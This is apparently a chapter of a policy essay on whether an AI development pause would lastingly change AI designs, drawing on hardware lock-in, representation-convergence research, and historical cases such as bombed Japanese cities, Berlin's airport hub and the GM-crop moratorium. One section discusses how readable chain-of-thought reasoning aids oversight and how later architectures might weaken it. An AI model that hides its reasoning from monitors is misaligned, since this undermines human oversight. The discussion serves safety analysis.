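The amount of money being spent on chips is a reason to think they might shape the design of later AI. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's blog post, estimates that the largest cloud companies are committing another $500 billion to GPU infrastructure, which would bring the total to more than a trillion dollars. The writer Gwern, in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, argues that anyone who spends $50 billion on GPUs, and another $50 billion on everything around them, will want conservative designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialized for transformers could lead researchers to neglect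 text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage several times instead of writing it one token at a time.

Nevertheless, developers have changed the transformer a good deal. The main alternatives to ordinary attention keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every earlier token. Mamba, the best-known of the "state space models", works this way. A fixed-size summary saves memory and computing time on long texts, but the model can no longer look up an individual earlier token. Hybrid models therefore use attention in some layers and fixed-size summaries in others.

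Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified the designs of 58 model releases, with these results:

| Period | Releases | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 (36%) |
| January to September 2026 | 27 | 17 (63%) |

These figures overstate the move away from transformers, because a model that only mixes different kinds of attention also counts as a hybrid. The researchers picked the releases by hand and could include only published designs, so the most capable closed models may differ.

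A separate review covered eleven leading models whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. All eleven kept some way of looking up individual earlier tokens, but their designs differed. In Kimi K3, three of every four attention-type layers keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, while K2-Horizon uses full attention throughout. MiniMax's models went from a hybrid design to full attention and then to a different hybrid.

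Lock-in could explain why developers still use attention, but so could its technical strengths. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports tests in which a model had to recall which items had appeared together earlier in a text. Transformers succeeded fully and Mamba came close, while two other state space models failed. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) notes that designs without attention are competitive at smaller scales, but that many large, efficient models still keep some full attention.

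The same paper describes ways to convert a trained transformer to another design while keeping most of its weights, which makes switching easier. Text diffusion also seems less firmly ruled out than *Beyond Moore's Law* suggests, because researchers can adapt an ordinary language model to generate text this way.

It's harder to move away from the chips. Tan and colleagues explain that Mamba-2 can process text in blocks using matrix calculations, which suits existing hardware. Makers of rival typewriters similarly adopted the QWERTY keyboard. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) finds that the chips of four independent makers have converged over 15 years. This makes it easier to switch from Nvidia, the dominant maker, to another GPU maker, but not to a different kind of chip.

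*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence chips too, by writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available and so creating a market for it. But this takes time and money. After a ten-year delay, AI seems most likely to still consist of neural networks running on descendants of today's chips, but to handle memory and reasoning differently.

### Do different designs learn the same things?

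A change of design would matter less if every design learned much the same things from the same data. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A representation is the set of numbers a network uses internally for a given input, such as a sentence or a picture. The hypothesis is that as networks get larger, their representations become more alike and approach a shared model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, a delay might change the design of later AI without much changing how it understands the world.

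*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two errors in how researchers had measured the similarity between networks' representations. First, some common measures show similarity even between unrelated representations, and this false similarity grows as the representations contain more numbers. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by coincidence. Larger networks could therefore appear more alike than smaller ones even when they are not.

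To correct for this, the researchers shuffled one network's representations so that they no longer belonged to the same inputs as the other's. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled versions produced. After the correction, the overall convergence largely disappeared, but the same inputs were still close neighbors in different networks. Two networks might both place cats near dogs, for example, but differ in how near, and in where they place animals relative to machines.

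Most of this work compares transformers with one another or with image networks. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared a small transformer with a small Mamba model in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They broke down each model's activity into thousands of features that each respond to certain tokens, such as times in a table. For each of Mamba's 12,288 features, they found the transformer feature that responded to the most similar set of tokens in a large sample of Wikipedia. They counted 99.98 percent of the Mamba features as aligned.

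The threshold for a match was a score of only 0.35 out of 1, at which both features respond to just 35 percent of the tokens that activate at least one of them, so the result does not establish near-perfect agreement. The researchers also took the best match from 32,768 candidates without checking how close a match would arise by chance, which resembles the second error that Gröger and colleagues identified. *Infrared Universality of Collective Dynamics across Transformer and State-Space Architectures* (2026) also finds large-scale patterns in the two designs that are related but not identical.

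Language models can represent problems in similar ways but use those representations differently to produce answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each model's layers at the point where its activity first showed whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 out of 1 before that point and 0.274 after it.

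Mathematics was a partial exception. Models were more alike there on problems that most of them got right, rather than on problems that most got wrong as in the other subjects, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic. This fits the evidence on multiple invention, since people are also more likely to find the same solution when few solutions work.

Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks, whose connections are random, were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. Much of the apparent convergence therefore seems to come from shared architecture rather than from learning about the same world. Some may also come from the similarity measure, which Gröger and colleagues criticize. All the language models in the study were transformers, so a different design might have less in common with them.

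Models that perform equally well can work differently inside. In the recall tests, transformers linked related items using attention, while Mamba used a separate component that combines neighboring tokens. A researcher who knew only the transformer's method would have looked in the wrong part of Mamba. Overall, the evidence suggests that later AI would share many of the associations that present models learn, but it gives little reason to expect the same reasoning and even less to expect the same goals.

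### Better understood, or harder to read?

Safer or better understood designs would need more than time to catch up with the transformer, which weakens the case for delaying AI to let them do so. In Arthur's model, closing both factories doesn't reduce the leader's lead, and the trailing technology needs a subsidy or a change in what customers want to catch up. Hooker likewise calls for sustained public and private funding for unusual hardware. A ten-year delay would allow three to five rounds of ordinary chip development, but hardware made from new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so the delay might end just before it was ready.

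After a delay, the transformer might also be the design that people understand best. Nagaraj and colleagues note that research into the inner workings of AI models still concentrates on transformers. Unless that changes, ten more years of this research would mostly improve our understanding of transformers. That would be a benefit of waiting, but developers would lose part of it if they then switched to another design.

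The opposite argument is that present systems have a useful feature that later ones may lack. Today's models often work through hard problems in ordinary written language, so people can read much of their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this a fragile opportunity for safety. It depends partly on the transformer, which needs written steps as a kind of working memory for long chains of reasoning. A new architecture might do more of this work internally. If so, superintelligence might be easier to oversee if it arrived soon than if it arrived after a decade of architectural research.

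This is a serious argument against some kinds of delay, but it doesn't show that waiting is worse overall. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model does, and changes in training could make it less readable even without a delay. Later designs might not be much worse, either. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) finds that models that reason without text still perform less well, and that their reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor. The result depends on the task and the monitoring system.

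Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers consider readability when deciding whether to use a new architecture. Governments that agreed on a delay could make this a condition for resuming development. Without such a condition, developers would probably choose whichever design performed best.

### What the pause stops

So far "delay" has meant slowing everything at once. An actual pause would stop some activities and allow others, and different pauses would favor different designs.

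A halt to large training runs would not stop small experiments, chip production or the use of existing models. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that developers fix the mix and placement of a model's layers during its main training run. Existing models would therefore keep their basic design unless researchers managed to convert them. Companies would have reason to get more out of those models, and chipmakers to build chips for running them, which would strengthen the transformer's position. Researchers could test many new designs at small scale, but they couldn't find out which ones still worked at large scale, where many alternatives have so far had to be combined with attention. When the pause ended, companies might rush into large versions of untested designs, as American utilities did with reactors. An overhang, or stock of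 unused chips and methods, would let them move quickly.

A halt to chip production would have nearly the opposite effect on research. Every existing chip would become more valuable, so companies would look for designs that did more with less computing and memory. Dubach's summary of a later essay by Hooker suggests there is a lot of room for this, since Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters (weights), outperforms the older Falcon, with 180 billion. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, points out that very large models run inefficiently on most chips already in use, so a halt would also limit model size. It would therefore favor efficient hybrids that run on GPUs. It would hurt any design that needed new hardware, unless the rules exempted experimental chips.

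A longer chip halt might weaken the GPU's lead. Chips wear out and engineers move to other work. If production stopped for many years, manufacturers would have to rebuild much of their expertise anyway, so some might choose a different design. Export controls, which keep advanced chips from certain countries, offer a small hint of how people respond to scarcity. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* reports that these controls have increased demand for software that isn't tied to one maker's chips.

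Stopping research on algorithms while allowing larger training runs would do the most to preserve present designs. Developers would build bigger versions of existing transformers and hybrids, and chipmakers could specialize for them with little risk. Readable reasoning would be more likely to survive, but so would any faults of current designs, because a ban on new architectures would also stop people from inventing safer ones. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a small team can try out an idea on a few GPUs, which are harder to find than a chip factory. Usama and Chang's whole study took about 30 hours of GPU time.

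A halt to deployment would let companies train new models but not sell them. Much of the work on hybrids aims to make long texts cheaper to process, which matters most to a company with many customers. Without those customers, developers might care less about running costs and more about how well a model performed in their own research. They would also have less income to spend on chips. Since hardware investment depends on a commercial use that lasts more than three years, a long halt would make specialized chips a riskier purchase and leave more room for alternatives later. But fewer people outside the companies could study the new models, so a safer design might emerge without outsiders being able to tell that it was safer.

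## Bombed Japanese cities and Berlin's lost airport hub

When a pause in AI ends, development may return to its old course or stay on a new one. Economists have similarly studied whether cities and industries return to their old course after a temporary shock. War and new borders have sometimes disrupted some places severely for a time while barely affecting others, which lets economists compare the two.

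### One resting point or several

If you push a ball up the side of a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom, because the bowl has only one resting point. In an egg carton, the ball rolls back after a light push, but a hard push sends it into the next hollow, where it stays. A permanent change after a temporary shock is therefore evidence of more than one resting point. A recovery is weaker evidence that there is only one, because the push may have been too gentle.

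In *History and Industry Location*, Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2007) work out how much better another location must be for an airline to move its hub, the airport where its passengers change planes. Creating a hub has a sunk cost, which is money the airline can't get back if it leaves. The airline therefore moves only if the gain from a better location exceeds the cost of creating a new hub.

Suppose a hub is worth 12 in Berlin and 10 in Frankfurt, and a new one costs 5. An airline already in Frankfurt won't pay 5 to gain 2, and an airline in Berlin has no reason to leave, so an airline in either city stays where it is. Now suppose a shock cuts Berlin's value by 8, to 4. Moving to Frankfurt gains 6 and costs 5, so the airline moves. When Berlin's value returns to 12, the airline stays in Frankfurt.

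The shock has a permanent effect only if a new hub costs more than the 2 that the airline could gain by returning to Berlin and less than the 6 that it gained by leaving. If a hub cost only 1, the airline would move back after the shock, and if it cost 10, the airline would never have left.

The expected length of the shock also matters, because these values are totals over many years. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a steady loss lasting ten years adds up to about a quarter of the same loss lasting forever. If a permanent shock would reduce Berlin's value by 8, one that the airline expected to end after ten years would reduce it by only about 2, and the hub would stay.

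### Japanese cities after the war

In the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. Some cities lost as much as half their population, counting refugees. Davis and Weinstein tested whether the bombing permanently changed the relative sizes of cities in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002).

The sample was the 303 Japanese cities with more than 30,000 people in 1925. About four-fifths escaped almost unharmed, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. The Americans spared Kyoto because of its historical importance, and Sapporo was largely out of range. The second atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because clouds hid the primary target, Kokura.

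Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960. Wartime growth had causes other than bombing, so they used only the part that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict. They estimated a coefficient that would be 0 if cities regained none of their lost share of the population and −1 if they regained all of it. The estimate was −1.05, so the typical city had fully recovered its relative size by 1960.

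If the Americans happened to bomb fast-growing cities more heavily, the recovery would look faster than it was. After allowing for prewar growth, the researchers found that cities had regained about three-quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took somewhat longer than most cities. Even if most of the missing people were refugees who later went home, their return does not fully explain the recovery. The atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 percent of Hiroshima's population and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's. Many Japanese people also feared radiation and discriminated against survivors, and people could have moved to other cities of similar size close by.

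Government aid explains little of the recovery. The populations of the four worst-hit cities grew by 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960, and reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Davis and Weinstein give more weight to geography, because bombing doesn't remove a harbor, a river or a plain. Japan's densely settled regions had stayed much the same for centuries, through civil wars, isolation and industrialization.

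In *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, Davis and Weinstein studied eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and again found no support for more than one stable outcome. Cities typically recovered even their particular prewar industries. Redding and colleagues report that other researchers found similar recoveries in West Germany and Vietnam, although two studies found some lasting change in the sizes of West German cities.

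These results are strong evidence that cities recover from destruction, but weaker evidence that they could not have developed elsewhere. Redding and colleagues point out that surviving roads, buildings and property rights gave people reasons to rebuild in the same places. The cities also recovered only in relative size, which did not undo the loss of life.

### Why Berlin's hub didn't return

In 1937 Berlin had the largest airport in Europe and handled 30.8 percent of Germany's air passengers, while Frankfurt handled 9.5 percent. After the war, Berlin lay about 200 kilometers inside communist East Germany. West Berlin, which belonged in practice to West Germany, had only about 60 percent of the city's prewar population and had lost its economic hinterland. Planes from West Germany could reach it only through a few air corridors.

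Frankfurt had overtaken Berlin by 1960. In 1988 it handled 36.5 percent of West Germany's passengers and Berlin 8.4 percent, almost the reverse of their prewar shares. Germany reunified in 1990, and the next year its parliament voted to return to Berlin, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. Berlin's share fell slightly between 1992 and 2002, and in 2002 the city had only the fourth-largest airport in the country.

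Frankfurt's selection looks like one of Arthur's small events. Before the war, the airports of Frankfurt, Cologne, Hamburg and Munich each had about 10 percent of the traffic. Redding and colleagues think Frankfurt most likely succeeded because the US military chose it in 1948 as the European terminal for its air transport service. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the Berlin airlift, which supplied West Berlin during a Soviet blockade. It also gained a second runway.

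But perhaps Frankfurt had simply become the better location. Redding and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They compared Germany with 15 other European countries. In every one of these, the largest airport in 1937 was still the largest in 2002, and it served the country's largest city. Germany was the only exception on both counts, so a general change in aviation is an unlikely explanation.
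- They measured how close each German airport was to destinations around the world. The average distance was 3,818 kilometers from Frankfurt and 3,838 from Berlin, far too small a difference to matter.
- They separated local passengers from people who were changing planes or had traveled a long way to the airport. About 4.6 million of Frankfurt's 24 million departing passengers in 2002 had started within 50 kilometers, compared with 5.1 million in Berlin. Frankfurt's dominance therefore came from its role as a hub rather than from local demand.
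- They estimated what would happen if the hub moved to Berlin. German airports would lose about 2.1 million departing passengers a year, or 3 percent of the total.

Assuming a generous profit of €10 per passenger and a 3 percent discount rate, that loss is worth about €0.7 billion. Berlin's planned new terminal was expected to cost around €2 billion, and it was at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt. So Frankfurt was a slightly better location in 2002, but its advantage was too small to justify moving the hub there if it had already been in Berlin. Without the division of Germany, the hub would probably have stayed in Berlin.

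This estimate assumes the rest of German air traffic would stay the same. The data also end 12 years after reunification, and on the stricter estimate the Japanese cities took longer than that to recover fully. But those cities were visibly recovering by that point, whereas Berlin's share showed no sign of recovery.

The change left most travelers about as well off as before, but it mattered more to people whose jobs depended on having the hub in their city.

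### Towns that outlived their portages

A portage is a place where people carry boats or cargo overland, for instance around rapids. In colonial Virginia, tobacco growers sent their crops down the James River in small boats. Ocean-going ships couldn't get past the falls, so merchants traded there, and the settlement became Richmond. Canals and railways removed the need for this stop in the 19th century, but Richmond remained a city.

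Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, found the same pattern across much of the United States. Many of the portage sites they studied lie on the fall line, where rivers in the Southeast drop toward the coastal plain. The average county at such a site had 13.1 percent of the water-transport jobs along its river in 1880 and 2.6 percent by 1930. Yet places within 15 miles of a portage site are still at least 50 percent denser than comparable places in the same river basins, whether measured by population or light at night.

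Sites that once served more trade are also larger today. Farmers in the large river basin above Augusta, Georgia, sent their crops to the falls there. Louisville, Georgia, lies at the falls of a river with a much smaller basin. It was briefly the state capital around 1800 but now has roughly a tenth of Augusta's population.

Only a small share of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that share is smaller in portage towns than elsewhere, so old housing probably doesn't explain why people stayed. Bleakley and Lin think the old trade solved a coordination problem. People and businesses gain from being near one another, and many sites would have served equally well, so they went where others already were. Bleakley and Lin can't rule out that some other large, old investment keeps people there.

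This is large-scale hysteresis, since the effect has outlasted its cause by more than a century. Portage towns didn't even shrink relative to similar places. As far as these results show, the country is no worse off for having cities at portage sites, because nearby sites had much the same natural advantages.

### Why the results differ

Bombing destroyed what people had built in Japanese cities but left the cities' natural advantages intact. For more than 40 years, the division of Germany took away Berlin's advantages as a hub. Railways and canals permanently ended the advantage of a portage but left the town and its inhabitants in place.

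| Case | What the place lost | How long the shock lasted | Did a rival take over? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cities | People and buildings | Months of heavy bombing | No | Recovery within 20 years |
| Berlin's hub | Access and local demand | Over 40 years | Yes, Frankfurt | No return by 2002 |
| Portage towns | The reason for their location | Permanently | Usually not | The towns remained |

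Natural advantages probably explain part of the contrast. Bleakley and Lin suggest that these advantages vary more in Japan than in the flat Midwest and coastal South, where one riverside site is much like another. A mountainous country has fewer good places for a large city, so people have more reason to return to the old ones.

The length of the disruption also matters. The heaviest bombing of Japan lasted five months, and everyone could see when it had ended, so other Japanese cities had little time to replace Hiroshima. By contrast, fewer than one in ten West Germans in the 1980s expected reunification in their lifetimes. Airlines had good reason to invest in Frankfurt, and by 1990 it had the runways, terminals and connecting flights of a hub.

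### Four conditions for a return after an AI pause

These cases suggest that AI development would be most likely to return to its old course under four conditions:

1. The advantages behind the old course survive the pause. For a leading country these might include good universities, cheap electricity and willing investors.
2. The old course is better by more than it costs to switch back to it.
3. The pause is short, and people expect it to be short.
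4. No rival uses the pause to build a replacement.

A one-year pause by all the major developers would probably meet all four conditions. Engineers would keep their skills, chip factories would still stand, and no developer would gain an obvious opening. The same companies would probably resume with much the same designs. If one country halted development for ten years and investors expected the halt to be permanent, the situation would much more closely resemble Berlin's.

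The second condition works differently for people and for factories. A country might lose researchers quickly and win them back once it offered the best jobs again, but researchers like to work near each other, which could keep them in a new center even after the old one reopened. A chip factory is so expensive that its owner would be slow to leave, but if a rival country had built its own factories in the meantime, few companies would pay to build them a second time.

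The effect of a pause could depend on how long people expect it to last, as well as on its actual length. If a government wants its developers to keep their place, it should announce a believable end date. If it wants to move them permanently to a safer design, it may need to commit to a pause long enough for companies to invest in that design. Redding and colleagues likewise stress the importance of commitment and credibility in policies meant to change where an industry settles. Laws and agencies created for a pause could also outlast it, just as towns at portage sites survived after the portages fell out of use.

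### Limits of the comparison

An AI developer might not have the time to recover that bombed cities had. On the stricter estimate, the cities were still about a quarter short of full recovery in 1960, which hardly mattered because they would exist for centuries. But if the AI transition arrived while a country was still a quarter short of regaining its lead, and the country in front then gained lasting power, the gap might never close. A temporary shock could therefore have a permanent effect even if there is only one resting point.

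Davis and Weinstein could average over 303 Japanese cities, and Redding and colleagues could compare Germany with 15 other countries. The AI transition will happen only once, so researchers will have no world without it to use as a comparison. Even in Japan, the average doesn't guarantee that any particular city recovered.

AI's equivalent of a harbor is also harder to identify. A coastline stays in place for thousands of years, but the most useful resource for AI might be chips in one decade and electricity or data in the next. The old leader's advantages might therefore lose their value during a pause for reasons unrelated to the pause.

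Finally, these studies measure where people and passengers went, and the old location was usually about as good as the new one. The possible outcomes of the AI transition differ far more in value. Even if every company returned to its old rank after a pause, safety research done in the meantime could have made a disaster less likely.

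## The recombinant DNA pause and Europe's halt on GM crops

An AI pause would be deliberate, so its supporters could plan how it should end. Genetic engineering has had two deliberate halts, and they ended very differently. In 1974 biologists put off some experiments for about seven months, after which the field grew enormously. In the late 1990s European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow almost no GM crops.

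### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s they found that one enzyme cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends that attach to any other DNA cut the same way. They could then put a gene from a virus or an animal into a bacterium, which copied the gene as it multiplied.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus caused tumors in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Another biologist called Berg to object, and the laboratory put off the experiment.

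In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The pause was to last until there was a better assessment of the hazards or a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that many scientists disliked the request but everybody complied.

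About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, in February 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who later issued the US rules as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that the scientists' main difficulty was that they knew too little to judge the risks, and the experiments they feared were the ones they could have learned more from. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, and an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules the next day.

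### How the American rules loosened

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 matched precautions to the supposed risk of each experiment. Some experiments had to be done in secure laboratories, and others had to use bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines banned a few experiments. They applied only to research funded by the NIH, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

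Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, lists the main changes:

| Date | What the NIH did |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Eased the rules and added a procedure for revising them |
| January 1980 | Lowered the precautions for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies |
| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 |
| April 1982 | Kept the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money, after some scientists had proposed a voluntary code |

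The NIH had new evidence for these changes. By 1977, for example, participants at a conference had dismissed the fear that K-12 might turn into an epidemic germ. The revision procedure also made it easy to act on such evidence. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open committee meeting, and its director decided afterward.

In 1977, members of Congress introduced several bills on recombinant DNA, one of which would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was complete. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had become law, undoing it would have required another act of Congress.

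### What the pause cost

The pause held up a limited set of experiments for seven months. The rules that followed were more expensive, because researchers needed secure laboratories for work that later turned out to be harmless. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) reports that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory built one in Heidelberg that was soon obsolete. It also describes European scientists' fear of falling further behind. One scientist recalled that a colleague suspected Americans had got the first interesting results and were now stopping others from catching up.

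Restraint also affected who got the credit. In 1973, two years after Mertz gave up the virus experiment, another student from the same laboratory cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Mertz moved to England and turned to other research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that histories of the field have neglected Mertz's contribution. Some scientists also broke the rules, including a group at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing to clone the insulin gene.

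But the field's overall course hardly changed, so for the science as a whole the episode was close to a short pure delay. By 1995 recombinant DNA dominated biological research, and most experiments were unregulated. Useful products had taken longer than scientists predicted in 1975, which Berg and Singer attribute to unexpected technical difficulties.

Berg and Singer report that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The early precautions may have prevented some harm, but most of those experiments took place under looser rules, so the danger was probably small from the start. Nobody could have known this in 1974, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay.

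The pause did have some permanent effects. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its main legacy as a model in which scientists regulate themselves, rather than any particular rule. Berg and Singer, who both helped organize Asilomar, write that the public debate produced a consensus for a measured approach, and that scientists escaped restrictive national laws. But they regret that, because the debate had focused on the technique, governments later judged GM plants more strictly than plants from ordinary breeding, even when breeders knew less about the genetic changes in the ordinary ones.

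### Europe stops approving GM crops

By October 1998 the European Union had approved 18 GM products, including several crops, under a 1990 law. It then approved no more for over five years.

Europeans had recently lost confidence in official assurances about food. In March 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, unlabeled and mixed with ordinary soybeans.

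In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The five governments held 30 of the 87 votes in the EU's Council, and 26 were enough to prevent a majority for approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops itself when governments deadlocked, but chose not to. Because no law required the halt, people called it a *de facto* moratorium.

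The EU passed a stricter approval law in 2001 and rules on labeling and tracing in 2003. That year, the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization, which later ruled that the halt had caused undue delay. By then the Commission had ended the halt by approving imports of a GM sweet corn in May 2004.

The end of the moratorium changed little in European farming. Applications for field trials had fallen by about three-quarters in the years after 1998. Since 2004 the EU has approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a potato for industrial starch, in 2010. The German company BASF stopped selling it two years later, and a court annulled the approval in 2013. The only GM crop that European farmers still grow is an insect-resistant corn that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt.

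In 2013, EU farmers grew about 148,000 hectares of GM corn, mostly in Spain. That was less than 0.1% of the roughly 175 million hectares of GM crops grown worldwide. By 2022, only Spain and Portugal grew the corn, on less than 100,000 hectares combined. But the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import, and European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soy. The halt therefore affected where farmers grew GM crops much more than whether Europeans used them.

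In 2015 the EU allowed each country to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop without having to prove it was dangerous. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, soon used this right. Supporters of the opt-outs hoped this would end the deadlock, since governments that disliked GM crops would no longer need to block them for everyone. But the EU has not approved any GM crop for cultivation since then.

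### Gene editing under the old rules

In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Plant breeders can use it to make small changes that might have arisen naturally, without adding a gene from an unrelated species. The EU's 2001 law was written for earlier techniques. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered plants made with newer methods such as CRISPR.

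In 2021 a Commission study concluded that the law did not suit many gene-edited plants, partly because a laboratory can't always tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on June 17, 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sorts these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding. The regulation limits the number and size of the changes allowed in these plants, and the GM rules no longer apply once an authority has confirmed that a plant qualifies. More heavily edited plants, and those edited to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide, go into category 2 and stay under the GM rules. The regulation doesn't cover animals or microorganisms.

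Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the EU's new law the most radical change to its regulation of GM organisms in three decades. But crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law, because the EU sees no sign that the requirements for them need to change. *Review 606* from GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, also notes that the industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on existing GM crops.

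The new rules took effect on July 16, 2026, but they will apply only from July 17, 2028, according to the European Commission. As of December 2026, gene-edited plants therefore still face the older requirements. When the new rules apply, ten years will have passed since the court's ruling and seven since the study that found the old law unsuitable for gene editing. The NIH, by contrast, first eased its guidelines after two and a half years.

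### Two thresholds

Hysteresis can arise because changing a law is harder than keeping it. Suppose a parliament has 100 members and needs 65 votes to pass or repeal any law. It can halt a technology once 65 members support the halt, but it can't lift the halt until support falls to 35.

| Year | Members who want a halt | Is there a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | No |
| 2 | 70 | Yes |
| 3 | 50 | Yes |
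| 4 | 40 | Yes |
| 5 | 30 | No |

Opinion is the same in years 1 and 3, but only year 3 has a halt, because of what happened in year 2.

A halt may also create its own supporters. Suppose that once it begins, ten more members defend it because businesses in their districts have come to depend on it. In year 5, 40 members then favor the halt instead of 30, so it continues. The original support now has to fall to 25 before the halt can end.

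The recent EU reform had to meet a similar requirement. A law of this kind needs support from at least 55 percent of member governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The 18 countries that supported the agreed text represented about 66 percent, according to Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028*. If one or two medium-sized countries had changed sides, the old rules would have stayed.

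Opponents of GM crops had an easier task in 1999. A new crop could not be sold without approval, so they only had to block the majority needed for approval, not win one for a ban, and 30 of the 87 votes were enough to do that.

### How institutions stay changed

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argues that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. New institutions take substantial resources to set up, and people then learn to work within them and plan on them lasting. A citizen who prefers a different law has to persuade many others before anything changes, whereas a company with a better product can often win customers one at a time. Politicians also often design institutions so that their successors can't easily reverse them.

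Paul David, who made QWERTY the standard example of lock-in, applied similar ideas to institutions. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, gives three reasons why they persist:

- Shared experience tells people what to expect from one another. Friends who once met at a certain corner may go there again when they can't call each other, simply because each expects the others to do so.
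- Organizations need channels for passing on information and a shared language for it. Like machinery, these are expensive to build and last a long time.
- The rules of a complex organization have to fit together, so it's hard to change one without changing others.

All three are visible in Europe. Seed companies came to expect rejection, so they had little reason to develop crops for European farmers. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, and the next year Monsanto, the largest maker of GM seeds, withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in the EU. Regulators built procedures and expertise for assessing GM products. By 2026 five separate EU laws governed these products, from release into the environment to labeling and movement across borders, and the new regulation had to fit with all of them.

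Some groups also gained a stake in the restrictions. Organic farmers and food companies that promise customers GM-free products would have to work harder to avoid contamination if their neighbors grew GM crops. They are among those with the most to lose from category 1, because food from these plants will need no label. The campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe objects that such plants will be "invisible and undetectable", according to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026). On the other side, a coalition of 30 food and farming organizations welcomed the reform, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

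But an institution's survival alone doesn't establish hysteresis. David was arguing against economists who think people readily change institutions whenever it would benefit them. On that view, an old rule probably survives because it is still useful. To call the European restrictions hysteresis, we need to know whether the concern that caused them has gone.

### Did Europe's halt outlive its reasons?

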